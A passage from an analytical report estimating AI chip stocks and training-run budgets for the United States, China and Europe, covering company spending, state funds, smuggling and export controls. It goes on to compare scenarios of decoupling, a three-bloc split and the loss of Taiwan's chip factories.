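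For AI chips alone, world sales give a rough estimate. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and may sell another 33 million in 2026. Allowing three months for installation, about 42 million will be running by the end of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China at 9 to 1. Together, these figures give 34 million for the United States and about 4 million each for China and the rest of the world.

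Chinese companies can use more than that because they also rent chips abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* includes these rented chips and puts the gap at six or seven to one in 2027. That ratio would give Chinese companies about 5 million H100-equivalents today. Europe probably has 1–2 million, if its share of AI chips outside the two leading countries matches its share of data centres.

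| | United States | China | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2026 | $32.6 trillion | $21.6 trillion | about $26 trillion |
| Company investment, 2026 | over $785 billion | $140–210 billion | No comparable total |
| Main state programme | Over $5 billion for the Genesis Mission | About $60 billion a year, including company money | About €10 billion planned for gigafactories |
| AI chips in use, in H100-equivalents | about 34 million | 4–5 million | 1–2 million |
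| 0.4–1% of GDP | $131–326 billion | $86–216 billion | $105–263 billion |

### What Chinese companies spend

Alibaba invested 67.7 billion yuan ($10 billion) between April and June 2026, Tencent 52.8 billion and Baidu 11.4 billion. Tencent's and Baidu's capex had both nearly tripled in a year. Huxiu's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) estimates that at least 80 per cent of what Alibaba and Tencent invested went to AI.

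Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan over three years. It invested 126 billion in the financial year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. If it keeps investing at its June-quarter pace, it will have spent the full amount by about March 2027, nearly a year early.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes no accounts. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that by May the company had raised its budget for the year and given a larger share to Chinese chips. Huxiu guesses that its quarterly spending is similar to Tencent's, which would be about $30 billion a year, while Crowdfund Insider reports plans for up to $70 billion.

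The research firm Rhodium Group expects AI infrastructure spending by 13 listed Chinese companies to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance is not listed, so this total probably leaves it out. Including ByteDance, at up to $70 billion, brings the total to about $210 billion, the top of the range in the table.

These companies are running short of their own cash. In the June quarter, Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 44.7 billion yuan and Tencent's was minus 13.8 billion. Tencent's would have been plus 37.6 billion without advance payments for computing capacity, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). Tencent therefore prepaid about 51 billion yuan for compute on top of 53 billion yuan of capex, so capex figures alone miss nearly half of what it is committing.

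To cover such gaps, Alibaba sold $10.2 billion of shares, ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan and DeepSeek was seeking at least $11.9 billion. With a possible Tencent bond, the total would be about $57 billion, less than the $81 billion Anthropic raised in one day.

### What the Chinese state adds

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centres, with at least 80 per cent domestic chips. Trivium China (2026) points out that officials gave the same total in January 2025 as the investment the policy would bring about, so much of the money may come from companies. Even if the state paid for everything, the plan would cost about $60 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of GDP, which is less than the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP.

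China also has state investment funds. The third round of its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) in 2024. A national AI fund started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, some of which came from the Big Fund. The chip fund mainly buys stakes in chip factories and their suppliers over many years. It doesn't fund training runs directly, but it may increase the size of the largest Chinese run more than a subsidy to a developer would, because China is short of chips.

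### Why China runs out of chips before money

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at $20,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI assumes for the best version, Huawei's output for the year would cost $30 billion. The 13 companies in Rhodium's count are spending more than four times that on AI infrastructure, though some of it goes on foreign chips, memory and buildings.

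Huawei cannot make more AI chips because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. It has relied on foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. After that, the bigger problem is that its chips are weak, because export controls keep the most advanced manufacturing machines out of China.

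The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That looks exaggerated, because on Epoch AI's figures for 2026 a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half, though even that is far beyond what Huawei can manage.

Demand for Huawei's chips already exceeds supply. In September the company postponed the global rollout of its AI chips because it could not satisfy Chinese customers, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). More money is now going to the same factories. *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia's products to domestic suppliers.

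Smuggling has eased China's chip shortage. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Even if all were as old as the H100, they would provide over a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's output for 2026.

The shortage is also visible in the size of single sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the number and size of cooling units in satellite images to estimate that four AI buildings at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could supply 286 megawatts to their equipment. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the three buildings already running, and arrived at about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other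 Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match it.

Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, but it could still support a training run of about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a little over a third of that. A Chinese developer can therefore match a typical Claude training run at one site, but it lacks the compute to run many experiments and serve customers at the same time.

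Electricity is much less of a problem. Horinger uses about three times as much power per unit of computing as the newest American sites, but China can tolerate some inefficiency. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's enormous expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the gap.

Some people close to the industry think money matters more than chips. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's study of Chinese AI financing, expects finance to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. According to Stan, they hold this view because revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8 per cent of this year's spending, and an index of Chinese technology shares has fallen 43 per cent since late July. Stan puts the combined revenue of all Chinese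 models at about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

Wright may be right about the 2030s. To invest as much as the six American hyperscalers, China would have to spend 3.6 per cent of its GDP a year, compared with 2.4 per cent for the United States. But funding becomes a problem only once there are chips to buy. DeepSeek's difficulty also comes partly from the shortage, since scarce chips are expensive. In 2026 the Chinese state could raise $86–216 billion, or 0.4–1 per cent of GDP, which is three to seven times the value of everything Huawei will produce.

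### How to estimate the budgets

The estimates for companies start from the earnings of the leading American developers. Anthropic's annual revenue is about $68 billion, and about four fifths of that remains after it pays for the compute that serves customers. Under the simple market-size model, it could justify spending a third of the remainder, or $18 billion, on research compute. OpenAI would spend $25 billion if half of its compute budget went to research. If one training run takes between a tenth and a half of research compute spending, a leading American developer could justify spending $2–10 billion on it.

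Chinese developers have fewer resources. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which implies a Chinese training run of $0.6–3 billion. By the same method, a developer with a third of all Chinese model revenue could justify only $0.1–0.5 billion from that revenue alone. The full range is therefore $0.1–3 billion, and the upper end depends on companies such as Alibaba being willing to fund training with profits from their other businesses.

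For states, we assume that a government spends 0.4–1 per cent of its bloc's GDP in a single year, all of it on renting chips for one 100-day run. This is more generous than the historical precedents, where the spending covered whole projects. The supply limit is the cost of using every AI chip in the bloc for 100 days. Over that period, hardware costs about $3,000 per H100-equivalent at 2025 prices, and perhaps $2,000 for newer equipment.

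### Today's partial separation

Today American developers sell almost everywhere except China, and Chinese developers earn little abroad. Some American chips still reach China, legally or illegally. Taiwan's chip factories are working normally.

American companies can justify spending $2–10 billion on one training run, which would use at most about an eighth of their bloc's chips. Scarce chips make such a run expensive, but a company's limit is how much it is willing to spend, because its customers and experiments need the same chips. The American government could raise $131–326 billion alone by spending 0.4–1 per cent of GDP, and the whole bloc could raise $280–700 billion at the same rate. Using all the bloc's AI chips for 100 days would cost only $75–115 billion, so a government would run out of chips before it ran out of money.

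In China the state could raise $86–216 billion, but there are only enough chips for a training run costing $8–15 billion. The state could still help by pooling the country's chips. OpenAI had about an eighth of American AI compute at the end of 2025, and other estimates suggest a leading developer may control up to a quarter. With nine times as much compute in the United States as in China, all of China's compute would equal 45–90 per cent of a leading American developer's. Pooling could bring China close to the largest American company, but not to the United States if it pooled its chips too.

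Europe could raise more than China. For $105–263 billion, its governments could build 2.6–6.6 gigawatts of new data centres, holding the equivalent of roughly 3–8 million H100s. Europe would then have about as much AI compute as China has now, or more. But it would have to buy the chips from American companies and wait for them like other buyers. European companies have far less to spend. Mistral, the best-known European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so it could hardly have spent more than a few hundred million on one training run.

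### Two closed blocs

Suppose the blocs stop all trade in chips and models, while Taiwan keeps supplying the American side. Countries with a combined GDP of about $16 trillion side with China, and American developers lose 15 per cent of their customers. In the market-size model, their best training budget then falls by 22–28 per cent, to $1.4–8 billion.

Chinese developers gain customers in countries that American companies have to leave, which expands their market by about three quarters. But they lose access to Nvidia's chips. A Huawei chip costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300 and does about a fifth as much work, so each unit of computing costs 2.5 times as much. The cost of buildings and power does not rise by as much, so we assume that compute as a whole costs twice as much.

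Together these changes raise the best Chinese budget by 50–60 per cent, to $0.15–5 billion, but the training run it pays for is about a fifth smaller. This may overstate what China could fund, because many of its new customers would be in poorer countries and are used to getting Chinese models free.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of American controls would double the compute gap between America and China in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. In the two-bloc scenario, China would therefore have half as many chips as it would without strict enforcement, and the largest training run it could do by pooling them would be half as big. After that, the gap depends mainly on China's own chip production. By 2030 it would be 17:1 if production grows slowly and 5:1 if it grows quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent American compute through the hyperscalers, the gap would be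 5:1 or 3:1, respectively.

Looser export controls could increase China's computing power faster than any Chinese budget could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

### A self-sufficient Europe

In the third scenario Europe also closes its market and uses only its own chips and models. American developers now lose about 40 per cent of the customers they have today, because Europe accounts for a quarter of the economy open to them. Their best budget falls by 54–64 per cent, to $0.7–4.6 billion. Losing Europe would hurt them much more than losing the countries that side with China.

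Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) similarly argues that no single Western market, including the American one, can generate enough demand to match China's protected home market and production capacity, so allies have to pool their demand.

A European developer that won all the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic now earn in Europe would take in about $26 billion a year. By the same method, that would justify spending $0.7–3.5 billion on one training run. If compute cost twice as much, as in China, the budget would fall to $0.35–2.5 billion. Even this estimate is probably too high, because European customers would have to accept a worse model for some years.

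Self-sufficiency in chips is the weak part of the plan, because Europe has no equivalent of Nvidia, TSMC or the Korean memory makers. Its existing chips would allow a training run costing $2–6 billion at today's prices, but many would wear out before new European factories could replace them. European governments could raise about 20 to 130 times that amount, but for years they could spend it only on building factories.

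Europe does have one strong source of leverage in the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories use. Europe would probably do far better by trading those machines for chips than by trying to build a complete supply chain, but then it would not be self-sufficient.

### Losing Taiwan's factories

In the last scenario, the two blocs remain closed and war or a blockade stops chip production in Taiwan. The assumptions are that factories elsewhere, including TSMC's plants in Arizona, can replace a tenth of present output, that memory chips still arrive from Korea, and that the price of compute doubles. The doubling is a guess, but rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 with no interruption of supply.

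American companies could then justify $0.7–5.5 billion for one run. At first, the bloc would still have all its existing chips, so a government that pooled them could do a run as large as before. With so few new chips coming in, the largest possible run would shrink each year. If chips last four years, by 2030 the bloc would have about a third of the compute it has now.

China would lose much less because it has already lost access to TSMC. The world's chipmakers now produce more than 30 times as much computing power as Huawei. If their output fell to a tenth, the ratio would be about 4 to 1. The United States would still be ahead, but an expansion of Chinese chip production that looks too small to matter against Nvidia's present output might then become significant.

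In this scenario, a state's power to direct chips matters more than its budget. Raising $700 billion instead of $280 billion would not produce any more chips, but the state could use a priority order to move existing chips from advertising systems to a training run.

The table gives the results in current dollars. The state's budget is larger than the company's in every row, and the state runs out of chips to buy before it runs out of money.

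| Scenario and bloc | Company's budget for one run | State's sum at 0.4–1% of bloc GDP | Cost of all the bloc's AI chips for 100 days | Size of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today: US and partners | $2–10 billion | $280–700 billion | $75–115 billion | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Today: China | $0.1–3 billion | $86–216 billion | $8–15 billion | 1.4–1.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Two blocs: US and partners | $1.4–8 billion | $280–700 billion | $75–115 billion | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
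| Two blocs: China and partners | $0.15–5 billion | $150–375 billion | $8–15 billion | 7–9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Three blocs: US and other partners | $0.7–4.6 billion | $175–440 billion | $70–110 billion | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Three blocs: Europe | $0.35–2.5 billion | $105–263 billion | $2–6 billion | 3–7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Taiwan lost: US and partners | $0.7–5.5 billion | $280–700 billion | $75–115 billion at old prices | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, then falling |
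| Taiwan lost: China and partners | $0.15–5 billion | $150–375 billion | $8–15 billion | 7–9 × 10^27 FLOP |

Companies would run out of chips before revenue only near the top of some budget ranges. In a closed China, a $5 billion run would use between a third and three fifths of the bloc's chips for 100 days, and one company is unlikely to control that many. At the lower end, Chinese developers would run out of revenue first.

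The company figures could also be wrong by more than the ranges suggest. They are based on the assumption that a developer gives a run at least a tenth of its research compute, but most Claude runs in 2026 used far less. Revenue is also held at its late-2026 level, though Anthropic's has been growing several-fold a year.

### The cost of decoupling in lost output

Economists usually measure the damage from decoupling in GDP. IMF staff estimated in January 2023 that trade barriers between blocs would cost 0.2 to 7 per cent of world output in the long run, and that some countries could lose 8 to 12 per cent if technology decoupled too. Góes and Bekkers, of the World Trade Organization, also found in 2022 that some regions could lose as much as 12 per cent, with the largest losses in poorer ones. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about 10 per cent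 of GDP.

These losses would be enormous for the people who bore them, but they would hardly change the training budgets. A 7 per cent fall in GDP would reduce the American bloc's budget of $280–700 billion by $20–49 billion. The state would still have more than twice the money it needed to use every chip.

A fall in GDP would affect companies more. If demand for AI fell by 7 per cent along with GDP, their best budget in the market-size model would fall by 10–14 per cent. If demand fell by 12 per cent, it would fall by 17–23 per cent. Losing the European market and China's partners would reduce an American developer's budget by more than twice as much, and closing the border to chips would halve the largest run that China could do. A recession could also frighten the investors on whom companies now depend, but the GDP estimates do not measure that.

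### Does rivalry add money or waste it?

Supporters of a larger build-out see rivalry as a reason to spend. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. China supports domestic chips for much the same reason that Europe built its own alternative to GPS.

The opposing view is that much of this money pays for duplicated work. Huawei has to redo Nvidia's design work, and each bloc trains its own models to write the same software and answer the same questions. Rhodium Group describes "recursive self-denial" on all sides, with Beijing giving up American chips and those in Washington who favour strict controls giving up Chinese revenue.

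Both views can be correct, because one concerns total spending and the other concerns the largest single run. Suppose a developer serving the whole world would spend $8 billion on a training run, and two rival developers in separate blocs would each spend $5 billion. Rivalry would raise total spending by a quarter, but the largest run would be more than a third smaller. Rivalry raises the ceiling only if at least one bloc spends more on a run than the undivided market would have supported. The Chinese state has the money to do this but not the chips, and the American state has both but has so far spent very little.

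A large lead in compute can also weaken the pressure to spend. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes a laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot split all their work into parallel experiments. An American developer could therefore keep pace with a Chinese one while using a fraction of its own compute for research. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down for safety without falling behind. This holds only while the lead lasts, so some people who want a slower pace also want stricter export controls.

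Some duplication is also worth paying for as insurance. In the last scenario, a second set of advanced factories outside Taiwan would provide nearly all the new chips the American bloc could get, though it looks wasteful as long as TSMC can supply everyone. If those factories could replace a fifth of the lost output instead of a tenth, the bloc would have twice as much compute by 2030, however much its governments were prepared to spend.
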